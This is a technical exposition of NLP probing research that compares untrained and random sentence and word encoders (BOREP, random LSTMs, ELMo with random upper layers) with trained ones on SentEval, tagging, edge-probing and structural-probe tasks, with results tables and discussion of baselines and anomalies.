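The same encoder outperforms its untrained copy on tasks that resemble practical applications. Conneau and colleagues also ran their encoders on eleven such tasks. The inference-trained BiLSTM-max beats the untrained one on ten of them, including customer reviews, where it leads by 8.5 points, and ties with it on recognizing subjective sentences. The ten probing tasks evidently don't measure much of what inference training teaches. A negative gain on the probing tasks is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned nothing useful, and the applied tasks need their own random baseline.

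### Three random encoders with 4,096 dimensions

Wieting and Kiela provided that baseline a year later. They started from pretrained GloVe embeddings and built three encoders whose weights nobody trains:

- The bag of random embedding projections (BOREP) is their name for the single random matrix followed by pooling. It ignores word order.
- The random LSTM is a bidirectional LSTM with random weights. It pools the vectors for all the words into one.
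- The pooled echo-state encoder runs a random reservoir over the sentence in both directions. An ordinary echo-state network makes a prediction from the state at each step, but this one pools the states of all the words into a sentence vector.

They did tune a few settings, such as the reservoir's spectral radius, on development data. This is a form of fitting, but a very light one compared with training millions of weights.

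The evaluation used SentEval, a public collection of tasks for frozen sentence vectors. Four of its tasks concern sentiment or opinion: movie reviews, customer reviews, short opinion phrases and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In the others, a simple classifier must separate subjective from objective sentences, sort questions by answer type, recognize entailment or paraphrase between two sentences, or predict human ratings of how related or similar two sentences are.

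The two main trained encoders in the comparison were InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent is a BiLSTM-max trained on natural language inference, so its architecture is nearly the same as the random LSTM's. SkipThought was trained to predict neighbouring sentences and produces 4,800-dimensional vectors. The table gives the best of the three random encoders' scores for each task. Relatedness and similarity scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are accuracies.

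| SentEval task | Best random encoder | InferSent | Its lead | SkipThought | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78.1 | 79.7 | 1.6 | 79.4 | 1.3 |
| Customer reviews | 80.0 | 83.4 | 3.4 | 83.1 | 3.1 |
| Opinion phrases | 88.5 | 88.9 | 0.4 | 89.3 | 0.8 |
| Subjectivity | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 1.1 |
| Sentiment Treebank | 83.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 82.9 | −0.1 |
| Question type | 88.8 | 90.8 | 2.0 | 88.4 | −0.4 |
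| Relatedness | 86.1 | 88.5 | 2.4 | 85.8 | −0.3 |
| Entailment | 83.1 | 84.1 | 1.0 | 79.5 | −3.6 |
| Paraphrase | 74.1 | 76.4 | 2.3 | 73.2 | −0.9 |
| Similarity | 74.4 | 77.3 | 2.9 | 68.9 | −5.5 |

On average, InferSent scores 1.7 points above the best random encoder, and SkipThought scores 0.4 points below it. SkipThought's two large losses are on entailment and similarity, where the classifier has to compare two sentences. On the other eight tasks, it leads the random encoder by about 0.6 points on average. So its training helped, mostly with judging reviews, but very little given how much text it used.

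The average gap of 1.7 points in Wieting and Kiela is smaller than the one reported a year earlier by Conneau and colleagues, whose inference-trained BiLSTM-max beat its untrained copy by an average of 3.9 points on the same ten tasks. Some of the difference comes from the choice of baseline, because Wieting and Kiela compared the trained encoder with whichever random encoder did best on each task. The two InferSent-style models also differ in their embeddings and size, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to any one change.

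Random encoders likely do well on applied tasks because knowing which words a sentence contains helps with those tasks. Conneau and colleagues had already compared more than 40 sets of sentence vectors and found that the score on word content correlated positively with the score on every applied task they examined. If a review contains *dreadful*, for example, a classifier can often get the sentiment right without knowing how the words fit together. Random projections keep this information because they leave the pretrained embeddings largely intact.

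### Why the baseline needs equal dimensions

A longer vector gives the probe more parameters to fit, even if training contributed nothing to that vector. A two-class logistic regression has 301 parameters on a 300-dimensional average of word embeddings and 4,097 on a 4,096-dimensional vector.

Wieting and Kiela found that their random encoders generally scored higher with more dimensions, in line with Cover's theorem on separating points in high dimensions. They therefore ask for random baselines with the same number of dimensions as the trained encoder.

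The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the applied results that Conneau and colleagues collected, SkipThought beats averaged fastText embeddings by 88.4% to 83.4% on question type and by 85.8 to 82.0 on relatedness. But the best random encoders with 4,096 dimensions reach 88.8% and 86.1 on the same tasks, slightly above SkipThought. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the averages use fastText and the random encoders use GloVe, but it shows that a longer vector and a little random processing can account for gains that might otherwise be credited to training.

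As the untrained convolutional network showed, a random encoder can have the same dimensions as a trained one and still be a weak baseline, because its layers can make useful information in the input harder to recover. The best of several random architectures is a safer baseline than a single untrained copy of the trained encoder, but it shows whether training was worthwhile for the task rather than what training did to one architecture.

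Longer vectors may not always help a trained encoder. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged their BiLSTM-max encoder, the version trained on inference improved on the probing tasks, but the version trained on French translation did not seem to benefit. Extra dimensions give a probe more features to use, but training also affects what those dimensions encode.

### Word order and clause order still favour training

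Wieting and Kiela repeated the ten probing tasks with their own encoders. Random encoders again did well on many of them, but trained encoders were still better at detecting swapped words and swapped clauses.

A random LSTM can record that *are* came before *you* in "What are you doing out there?", but the probe has to learn from its labelled examples which order is normal. An encoder trained on language may already supply some of that knowledge.

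The gains that Conneau and colleagues report are consistent with this, though they vary with the training task. BiLSTM-max's accuracy at detecting swapped clauses rises from 68.3% untrained to 76.2% after training on German translation. On swapped words, the same training raises it only from 70.6% to 72.1%, while training on parse trees raises it to 82.1%. Human judges reached 98.0% on swapped words, well above even the best of these encoders. Training on translation seems to teach an encoder little about local English word order, perhaps because the encoder reads only well-formed English and never has to predict the next English word.

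The figures above are for LSTMs and convolutional networks from 2018 and 2019. No comparable test of random sentence encoders from 2025 or 2026 has been found, and recent experiments with random weights mostly use transformers.

### A conflict over the replaced-word task

The two studies disagree so much on one task, semantic odd man out (SOMO), that at least one of the results needs an explanation. Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences with another noun or verb. For example, one modified sentence ends with "if it was real or a spoonful" where the original had *ploy*. They chose replacements that form word pairs about as frequent as the original pairs, to keep a probe from relying on rare combinations. The probe has to tell modified sentences from intact ones. Human judges scored 81.2%.

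Untrained BiLSTM-max scored 73.3%, while the random LSTM of Wieting and Kiela scored 49.7%, which is chance. Both encoders are bidirectional LSTMs with random weights, pretrained embeddings and pooling over words. The 23.6-point gap is far too large to be sampling error on a test set of this size.

The higher figure is harder to explain, because the replacement can be anywhere in the sentence, so word order should be of little use, and averaged embeddings score only 54.2%. Conneau and colleagues were also puzzled, and suggested that some other bias of the architecture was responsible.

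In their own tables, logistic regression gets 73.0% on the same vectors, so the type of probe doesn't seem to matter much. Pooling apparently matters more, since the untrained LSTM falls to 51.1%, close to Wieting and Kiela's result, when the last hidden state replaces the maximum. Training hardly changes the score for six of the seven trained versions of BiLSTM-max, which lie between 73.2% and 73.6% whether they learned to translate, to parse or to copy their input. The seventh, trained on inference, drops to 62.1%.

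Conneau and colleagues take the flat scores to mean that the architecture already captures whatever BiLSTM-max can learn about the task. That is possible, but it would be odd if such different kinds of training left a real sensitivity to meaning at almost exactly the same level. The same pattern would appear if the data or the sentence processing introduced a cue that any encoder with max pooling could pick up. The convolutional network, which also uses max pooling, reaches 73.5% after autoencoder training and 73.3% after inference training.

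The untrained encoder's errors are peculiar too. On a sample of sentences that people also judged, its probe labelled 83% as modified, although only 52% were. It therefore wrongly labelled at least 31% of the sentences as modified, so its accuracy on the sample was at most 69%, compared with 73.3% on the full test set. The sample may have been unrepresentative. Conneau and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and the model's errors opaque.

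The dataset's labels are also not independent of its vocabulary. A simple classifier that sees only words and word pairs gets 39.9%, so reversing its answers would give 60.1%. The probable cause is a precaution that prevents any word from being used as a replacement in both the training and test sets. A word that signals a modified sentence in training can therefore occur in the test set only as an ordinary word, which misleads the classifier. This doesn't explain how a probe could score 73%, since a probe that learned the same association would be misled too.

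Padding is another possible cause. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros so that all have the same length. Version 1 of Facebook's example code for InferSent takes each dimension's maximum over the real words and the padding together, so a dimension that is negative for every word becomes zero if the sentence has padding. The vector then depends partly on which other sentences were in the batch. Version 2 removes this effect by replacing the zeros with a very large negative number before taking the maximum.

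The handling of padding can change scores on other tasks. Wieting and Kiela list the original InferSent at 86.3% on customer reviews and a version with corrected padding at 83.4%. They examine padding and pooling more closely in Appendix C, but only on three sentiment tasks, opinion phrases and subjectivity, not on SOMO.

Padding could explain the 73.3% only if it were also related to the labels. Replacing one word with another doesn't change a sentence's length, and a classifier given only the length scores 50.2%, so the batches would have to have been put together in a way that depended on the label, for example by grouping modified sentences. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and the InferSent code doesn't show which version, if either, Conneau and colleagues used in 2018.

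The remaining differences are the word embeddings, the number of layers and the vector size, and none is a convincing cause by itself. Conneau and colleagues got similar results with GloVe averages and fastText averages, and the encoder that scored at chance should have benefited from its longer vector.

No one appears to have published a correction or explained the gap. The 73.3% is unsafe to cite as evidence that random weights can detect a word that doesn't fit until someone reproduces it with padding masked and the test sentences in random order.

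## Why do random LSTMs tag words well only when labelled data are plentiful?

The random sentence encoders had two advantages: pretrained word embeddings and the 100,000 labelled sentences per task that Conneau and colleagues used to train the probes. Zhang and Bowman tested an untrained LSTM whose word embeddings were also random, and trained its probes on all the labelled sentences, a tenth of them or a hundredth. On part-of-speech tagging, the LSTM came within a few points of the best pretrained encoder when the probe had all the labelled sentences, but with a hundredth of them it did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag.

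### Four training tasks and an untrained LSTM

The study's main purpose was to compare training tasks, so the architecture and the source of the text stayed the same. Nearly all the encoders are two-layer bidirectional LSTMs that output 1,000 numbers per word, half from each direction. Each trained encoder learned one of four tasks from news-related text: translating English into German, predicting the next word (language modelling), writing the next sentence (skip-thought) or reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). The translation models used 1 or 5 million sentence pairs. The other three tasks need no translations, so their training sets had up to 63 million sentences.

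The bidirectional language model consists of two separately trained models, one for each reading direction. A forward-only language model reads from left to right and also uses 1,000 numbers per word. In the untrained LSTM, all weights and word embeddings are random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, and the biases are zero.

Each encoder was tested on part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and on supertagging, with 1,327 tags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). A supertag specifies what a word combines with and what the combination produces. In "the office", for example, the supertag of *the* is NP/N, meaning that it takes a noun on its right and forms a noun phrase. Supertags depend more on the rest of the sentence than parts of speech do, and the per-word rule gets only 71.6% of supertags right.

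The probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units and receives one word's vector from one layer of the encoder. Its training data come from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports 950,028 labelled training words in its version of the part-of-speech data, so a 1% sample is about 9,500 words, or 400 sentences.

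### The gap widens as labels run out

The table compares the untrained LSTM with the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The untrained LSTM's score comes from the first layer in the better of two random draws, and the language model's from its better LSTM layer.

| Task | Labels used | Per-word rule | Untrained LSTM | Language model | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
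| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| CCG supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| CCG supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| CCG supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

On parts of speech, the trained encoder's gain over the random LSTM is more than six times as large with the 1% sample as with the full data. With the 1% sample, the random LSTM scores 7.3 points below the per-word rule. On supertags it also scores below the rule, but only by 0.3 points in one draw and 1.4 in the other. These gaps are too small to matter because the choice of sample could shift the scores.

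These learning curves also show how many labels pretraining can replace. For part-of-speech tagging, the language model with 1% of the labels (94.8% accuracy) beats the untrained LSTM with all of them (93.8%). Even a bidirectional language model pretrained on only one million sentences reaches 93.8% with 1% of the labels. Supertagging is harder, and the larger language model needs between 1% and 10% of the labels to match the untrained LSTM with all of them.

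The amount of labelled data can change which encoder scores higher. With all the labels, the untrained LSTM scores 85.4% on supertags, higher than any autoencoder or forward-only language model. The best forward-only model scores 84.9%. It has no access to the words to the right, which often determine a supertag, whereas half of the untrained LSTM reads the sentence from right to left. But with 1% of the labels, the same forward-only model scores 76.2% and the untrained LSTM scores 62.0%. Someone who tested only with the full data might conclude that the forward model learned nothing about syntax from next-word prediction.

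With the smallest sample, every trained encoder beats the untrained one on both tasks when each is scored on its best layer, including layer 0. If only the LSTM layers count, the one exception is a skip-thought model trained on a million sentences, which gets 73.2% on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained LSTM's 74.5%.

### Predicting the neighbouring words

Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe on the untrained LSTM succeeds by memorization. A random recurrent network preserves the identity of a word and its neighbours, as the fading-memory argument predicts. The probe could therefore memorize which tag went with each configuration of words. If *back* had the tag "noun" after *the* in the training data, the probe would give it the same tag when *the back* appears again. With enough labelled text, many configurations in the test set will also have appeared in the training data.

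The hypothesis holds only if a probe can recover neighbouring words from the untrained LSTM's vectors. New probes tested this by predicting, from one word's vector, which word stood a fixed number of places away. In "I love NLP", a probe with an offset of −2 should predict *I* from the vector for *NLP*. The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the *Wall Street Journal* text.

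All the trained LSTMs did worse than the untrained ones, even the autoencoders, which had learned to reproduce whole sentences almost perfectly. Conneau and colleagues' autoencoder had shown the same weakness on word content.

The first layer was better than the second at identifying a word's immediate neighbours, while the second tended to be better at more distant words. This difference was clearest in the untrained encoders. In random LSTMs with up to four layers, accuracy peaked at nearby words in the lower layers and varied less with distance in the upper layers. A likely reason is that each layer, even without training, receives vectors that already contain some context and spreads that context further.

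The same caution applies to tagging scores for different layers. Earlier work on translation encoders found that the first layer was better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. The untrained LSTM shows the same pattern, with 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second in the first draw with all the labels. A difference between layers in a trained LSTM may therefore come from the architecture, so a study needs an untrained copy to tell whether training contributed to it.

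The untrained LSTM preserves word identity best in the neighbouring-word test, but it is clearly worse at tagging than the language models and translation encoders that use context from both sides of a word. This is strong evidence that training made the tags themselves easier to extract, because those encoders' advantage can't come from giving the probe better access to the words.

The evidence that the probe memorizes configurations is less direct, because the test shows only that the necessary information is available, not how the tagging probe uses it. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would compare accuracy on test words whose immediate context occurred in the training data with accuracy on those in new contexts. If the hypothesis is right, the untrained LSTM should lose much more accuracy on the new contexts than a trained one.

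### Why word pairs need more examples than word classes

Suppose there are 100 words like *back* that can be a noun or a verb, and 20 words that can come before them. Ten of these are determiners, such as *the*, and ten are pronouns, such as *they*. In this simplified language, the ambiguous word is always a noun after a determiner and a verb after a pronoun. A probe could learn the pattern in three ways:

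| What the probe learns | Minimum number of labelled examples |
|---|---|
| A tag for every word pair | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
| The effect of every preceding word | 20 |
| One direction that separates determiners from pronouns | 2 |

A lookup table of pairs doesn't help the probe with a pair it hasn't seen. Learning the effect of each preceding word takes far fewer examples, because an example of *the back* also helps with *the run*. The probe still needs an example for each of the 20 words, just as it needed one for *the* and another for *a* in the earlier three-word example. If pretraining has put determiners on one side of the vector space and pronouns on the other, one example of each class could be enough in principle. Real vectors don't separate the classes as cleanly, so the probe needs more examples, but the number depends on the classes rather than on the size of the vocabulary.

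A probe on random vectors probably mixes the first two methods. It can't rely on the second alone, because the effect of a preceding word often depends on the word being tagged. *To* makes *back* a verb in "to back the bill" but doesn't make *Chicago* a verb in "to Chicago".

In the actual experiments, the LSTMs have a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The 950,000 labelled words can cover at most 0.04% of them. The 45 part-of-speech tags form only 2,025 pairs, and even the 1% sample contains nearly five words for each of those on average. Memorization works as well as it does on the full data because language uses a small number of words and phrases very often. Many of these common combinations do not appear in the 400 sentences of the 1% sample.

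Layer 0 uses no context, so its scores show the effect of similarity between words alone. With all the labels, the language model's pretrained embeddings score 90.6% on parts of speech and random embeddings score 90.2%. With 1% of the labels (400 sentences), the pretrained embeddings still score 89.7%, while the random ones drop to 79.1%. The pretrained embeddings also beat the per-word rule on that sample by 7.9 points. The rule has no information about words missing from the sample, so much of this lead must come from words that the probe had seen rarely or never.

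Random context can also lower accuracy when labels are scarce. In the first draw, part-of-speech accuracy on the 1% sample falls from 79.1% at layer 0 to 74.5% at the first LSTM layer and 68.7% at the second. Each random layer mixes in more of the sentence, so the same word gets a different vector every time it occurs. The probe can learn which part of this variation is useful from 950,000 labelled words, but with 9,500 most of it acts as noise. In the trained language model, the first LSTM layer improves on the embeddings by 5.1 points even on the 1% sample.

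### Words that the probe has never seen

Zhang and Bowman do not report accuracy separately for words absent from the probe's training data. A probe on the untrained LSTM would have to guess the tag of such a word from the neighbouring words.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures how much a probe memorizes words by splitting the labelled sentences into two random halves and training the probe on one of them. The "seen" words occur only in that half and the "unseen" words only in the other, so both groups have similar frequencies. A large difference in accuracy between the groups indicates that the probe has memorized individual words.

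In an experiment with a pretrained Czech-to-English translation encoder, a linear probe trained on 50 sentences tagged 98.5% of seen words correctly from static word embeddings, but only 74.3% of unseen words. From the contextual vectors at the top of the encoder, it tagged 90.5% of seen words and 87.3% of unseen words correctly. With 30,000 sentences, the gap between seen and unseen words disappeared for the contextual vectors. Pretrained contextual vectors can therefore support tagging of new words after very few examples. The study didn't include an untrained encoder, so it doesn't show how much lower a random network would score.

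Ray Choudhury and Kalra came closer to that comparison, using transformers. They removed test items that a probe could get right by memorizing its training items. On all three of their part-of-speech datasets, randomly initialized BERT and RoBERTa lost a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained versions did. We would expect this if the memorization hypothesis were true, but the experiment kept the amount of training data fixed and used a different architecture.

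### Probe size and the scale of random vectors

All the tagging results above for the untrained LSTM come from one size of probe. For part-of-speech tagging, the probe has about 1.05 million weights, or roughly 110 for every labelled word in the 1% sample. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes may learn the task themselves and that they need more training data. Both effects could exaggerate how much the untrained LSTM's score changes with the amount of data, because a large probe may help it with the full data and overfit badly on the small sample.

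Hewitt and Liang tested probes of different sizes on pretrained ELMo vectors. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on their control task of random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, but real part-of-speech accuracy hardly changed, from 97.3% to 97.2%. A small probe might therefore widen the gap between trained and untrained LSTMs even when it is trained on all the labelled data, but they did not test this on an untrained encoder.

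The size of the numbers in the vectors could also matter. With weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the LSTM equations imply typical values of about 0.06 in the random embeddings, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.01 in the second. A probe needs larger weights to use smaller inputs, which can make training harder. Part-of-speech accuracy on the 1% sample falls in the same order, so poor optimization, rather than noise from random context, may explain some of the drop. Rescaling all the vectors to a common size before training the probes would help separate the two explanations.

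Hewitt and Liang later trained probes on ELMo with the same 100%, 10% and 1% samples of the labelled data, and found that smaller samples reduced accuracy more on the control task than on part-of-speech tagging. This supports the claim that real tags take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary ones. But when the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent, small samples also reduced accuracy on the real task considerably. A low score on a small sample can therefore mean that the task is hard even with a pretrained encoder, so measuring what pretraining adds requires a comparison with an untrained encoder on the same sample.

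The closest thing to a replication with random encoders uses online codelength, a single number that summarizes a probe's whole learning curve. According to Ray Choudhury and Kalra, Voita and Titov (2020) found much shorter codelengths for pretrained ELMo than for its random counterparts, even where accuracies were very similar.

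## What did ELMo with random upper layers score in edge probing and structural probing?

The vectors in Zhang and Bowman's fully random LSTM did not capture the similarity between words such as *a* and *the*. ELMo with random upper layers avoids this problem because its word vectors are pretrained, so similar neighbouring words affect a word's representation in similar ways. Two 2019 studies tested such networks. In edge probing, where a probe labels a given word or phrase, random layers provided part of the improvement that trained layers bring, with estimates ranging from under 30% to about half. In structural probing, where a probe reconstructs whole parse trees, the probe recovered 60% of the links between words with a random layer and 77% with trained ELMo.

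Layer 0 of ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) is a small convolutional network that turns the characters of each word into a vector, so endings such as *-ing* can affect the vector even when the word is rare. The two bidirectional LSTM layers above it learn to predict the next word in one direction and the previous word in the other. Each of the three layers produces 1,024 numbers per word.

### The edge-probing classifier

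Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, put a range of language tasks into a single format, edge probing. Each item consists of a sentence, one or two spans of consecutive words, and a label. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", the spans could be the verb *eat* and the phrase *strawberry ice cream*. The label then says that the phrase is the thing eaten. The probe receives the spans from the annotation and only has to find the label, in four steps:

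1. **Mixing the layers.** ELMo gives three vectors for word i. The probe learns how much of each to use for the task: eᵢ = γ(s₀h₀,ᵢ + s₁h₁,ᵢ + s₂h₂,ᵢ).
2. **Projection.** A learned matrix shrinks each vector from 1,024 numbers to 256. The two spans have separate matrices, because a verb and its object may need different information.
3. **Pooling.** The probe computes a score for each word in a span, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If *strawberry*, *ice* and *cream* get the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the span vector is the sum of their three vectors in those proportions.
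4. **Classification.** A small neural network takes the two span vectors together and outputs a separate probability for each label.

Pooling uses only the vectors inside the spans, so the word *I* can affect the prediction only if the encoder has put some information about it into the vectors for *eat* or *strawberry ice cream*.

Because every label has its own probability, the probe can output several labels or none. Tenney and colleagues therefore measure F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct labels that the probe finds):

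F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

### Random orthonormal matrices above a trained layer 0

Tenney and colleagues' simplest baseline, the lexical baseline, gives the probe only layer 0. For their random contextualizer, they kept the trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, both inside the LSTMs and in the projections between layers.

A square orthonormal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖ for every vector x.

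Tenney and colleagues don't say why they chose orthonormal matrices, but the likely reason is that a recurrent network applies the same weights at every word. A large square matrix of independent random numbers, scaled to preserve length on average, stretches some directions to nearly twice their length and shrinks others almost to zero, and applying it repeatedly makes the imbalance worse. A square orthonormal matrix preserves length in every direction. One that reduces the number of dimensions can't, and the LSTM's gates also weaken the influence of earlier words. Orthonormal weights should still make a fairly strong baseline, but the study didn't compare them with ordinary random ones.

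The learned mixture of layers also helps this baseline, because if the random layers are useless for a task, the probe can give them almost no weight and rely on layer 0. A probe on Conneau and colleagues' untrained convolutional network could not bypass the random layers, which is one reason that network could score below averaged embeddings.

### Scores on ten labelling tasks

The ten datasets cover both grammar and meaning. In constituent labelling, the probe predicts the type of a phrase, and in dependency labelling, it predicts the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject and verb. In coreference, it predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The proto-role tasks cover properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what happened. Winograd sentences contain pronouns that are hard to resolve from grammar alone. Relation classification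 covers links between nouns, such as cause and effect.

Tenney and colleagues show the random contextualizer's scores only in a chart. Voita and Titov (2020) built a random ELMo to the same design but measured accuracy, and their paper *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* gives exact figures for seven of the tasks. Their probes use one layer at a time, and the table gives their results for the first LSTM layer.

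| Task | Layer 0, F1 | Full ELMo, F1 | Layer 0, accuracy | Random LSTM layer, accuracy | Trained LSTM layer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
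| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Proto-roles, set 1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | – | – | – |
| Proto-roles, set 2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | – | – | – |
| Winograd pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | – | – | – |

Random context comes closest to replacing trained context on dependencies, relations and parts of speech. On dependencies, it adds 9.4 points to layer 0's score, compared with 13.1 for trained context. Single words often indicate the relation, which makes the result on relations less surprising. For example, *caused* suggests a cause-and-effect relation wherever it appears in the sentence. When Tenney and colleagues gave the layer 0 probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, the probe captured more than 70% of full ELMo's improvement on this task. A random LSTM can also carry information about some of those words into the spans.

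Random context adds only 1.7 points on constituents, compared with 10.5 for trained context, and only 3.3 on semantic roles, compared with 10.8. A shortage of labels can't be the main reason for these small gains, since the probes had about 1.9 million labelled phrases for constituents and 600,000 examples for semantic roles, but only 6,900 for the relation task. Within semantic roles, full ELMo improves by 19.0 F1 points on the core roles (who did what to whom) and by 8.8 on the others, such as purpose and negation. Core roles are closely tied to syntax, which the random layers may fail to make accessible.

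A small gap between random and trained layers doesn't always mean that random context is useful. On coreference, the gap is only 2.2 points, but the random layers add less than a point to layer 0's score. On the second proto-role dataset, even full ELMo gains only 1.0 point over layer 0, about the margin of error, and on the Winograd pronouns it gains nothing, so we can't learn much about training by comparing random and trained weights on these two tasks.

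Layer 0 is itself pretrained. It scores 69.1 on constituents, compared with 56.1 for GloVe embeddings, probably because it uses characters, which reveal a word's endings. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that many test items in these datasets also occur in the training data, which can also raise scores.

### How much of the improvement comes from the architecture

Tenney and colleagues attribute over 70% of full ELMo's improvement over layer 0 to the learned weights and so less than 30% to the architecture. But by the accuracies in the table, the architecture accounts for about half. Averaged over the seven tasks, accuracy is 4.9 points above layer 0 with random upper layers and 9.4 points above it with trained ones.

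The three tasks without accuracies can't explain the disagreement, because full ELMo improves so little on them that they barely affect the average. The difference in scoring might explain it. In Tenney and colleagues' version of edge probing, an uncertain probe may give no label a high enough probability to count, which lowers recall. Voita and Titov's version always picks the most likely label, which seems to favour weak vectors. On constituents, layer 0 gets 69.1 F1 but 75.9% accuracy, while the trained encoder's two scores differ by only 1.8 points.

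It is unclear whether this effect is large enough. The studies also differ in which layers the probe can use and when its training stops, and neither includes a measure of how much results vary between random draws. The 70% figure is best treated as specific to one set-up, especially since it averages over tasks as different as dependencies and constituents.

### A convolutional probe with a window of three or five words

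A random LSTM mixes neighbouring words arbitrarily. Tenney and colleagues also tested a baseline with no random encoder, in which the probe learns from the labelled examples how to combine neighbouring words. They kept the trained layer 0 and replaced the probe's projection step with a convolutional layer, which computes each word's new vector from a fixed window around it.

The convolutional probe closed 72% of the gap between layer 0 and full ELMo, averaged over tasks, with one word on either side, and 79% with two. By the same measure, the random contextualizer closed less than 30%, although its LSTMs covered the whole sentence. Most of the useful context is evidently close by, but random mixing leaves much of it in a form that the probe can't use well. The convolutional layer can use each neighbour separately before pooling, while the random LSTM has already combined them all into one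 vector.

The difference is clearest for constituents, where the random layers hardly help but the five-word window matches full ELMo. ELMo's large gain over the random layers on this task is therefore not evidence that it tracks long-distance structure. Pretraining seems mainly to have made information from nearby words easier to extract, and a probe trained on enough labels can learn to extract it without pretrained LSTM layers.

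Full ELMo keeps a larger lead over the convolutional probes on coreference, proto-roles and non-core semantic roles, which suggests that its smaller gains there depend more on distant words. Dependency labelling gives more direct evidence. The convolutional probes and the random contextualizer both do best when the two linked words are adjacent, and their scores fall rapidly with distance. Full ELMo loses only 7 F1 points when the words are eight positions further apart. This decline is expected in random LSTMs because their memory of earlier words fades, and pretraining largely overcomes it.

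### The structural probe

In edge probing, the probe is given the words that belong together. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) sets a harder test, in which the probe has to find the links between words.

A dependency parse connects the words of a sentence in a tree, and the tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), an article written to accompany the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." *Chef* and *was* are six words apart, but a single link joins them because it was the chef who was out of food. The adjacent words *store* and *was* have a tree distance of 4.

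The structural probe is a matrix B that should turn tree distances into distances between vectors. For words i and j, its predicted distance is

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

With a perfect B, this number would be 1 for *chef* and *was* and 4 for *store* and *was*. Training adjusts B to minimize

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|

where d_T is the true tree distance, n is the sentence's length and the outer sum runs over all training sentences. One matrix has to work for every sentence.

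Hewitt and Manning evaluate the predicted distances with two metrics. For the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), they build a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total predicted distance. UUAS is the percentage of the true tree's links that this tree contains, ignoring punctuation and link direction. The second metric, a Spearman correlation, compares the rankings of predicted and true distances from each word to the others, so it also measures whether distant words are in the right order.

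### Trees from a linear chain, averages and a random LSTM

Four baselines show how far the probe gets without trained context:

- The linear chain links each word to the next and needs no encoder.
- Layer 0 supplies ELMo's pretrained word vectors alone.
- The distance-decayed average replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the layer 0 vectors in the sentence. The weight halves with every step away from the word, so in the middle of a long sentence the word itself gets about a third of the total weight and each direct neighbour about a sixth.
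- The random BiLSTM passes the layer 0 vectors through one bidirectional LSTM layer with random weights and 1,024 output numbers, the same size as ELMo's.

| Input to the structural probe | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Distance-decayed average | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| Trained ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
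| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The linear chain finds almost half of the links because many English words attach to a neighbour. Layer 0 does much worse because it doesn't encode word position. If *the* occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so the predicted distance between them is zero and the spanning tree will tend to join them.

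Averaging fixes this by making the vectors of nearby words overlap, so words close together in the sentence tend to be close in the vector space. That is enough to recover something like the linear chain. The random BiLSTM beats the chain by 10.9 points. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly simple deviations from a linear chain.

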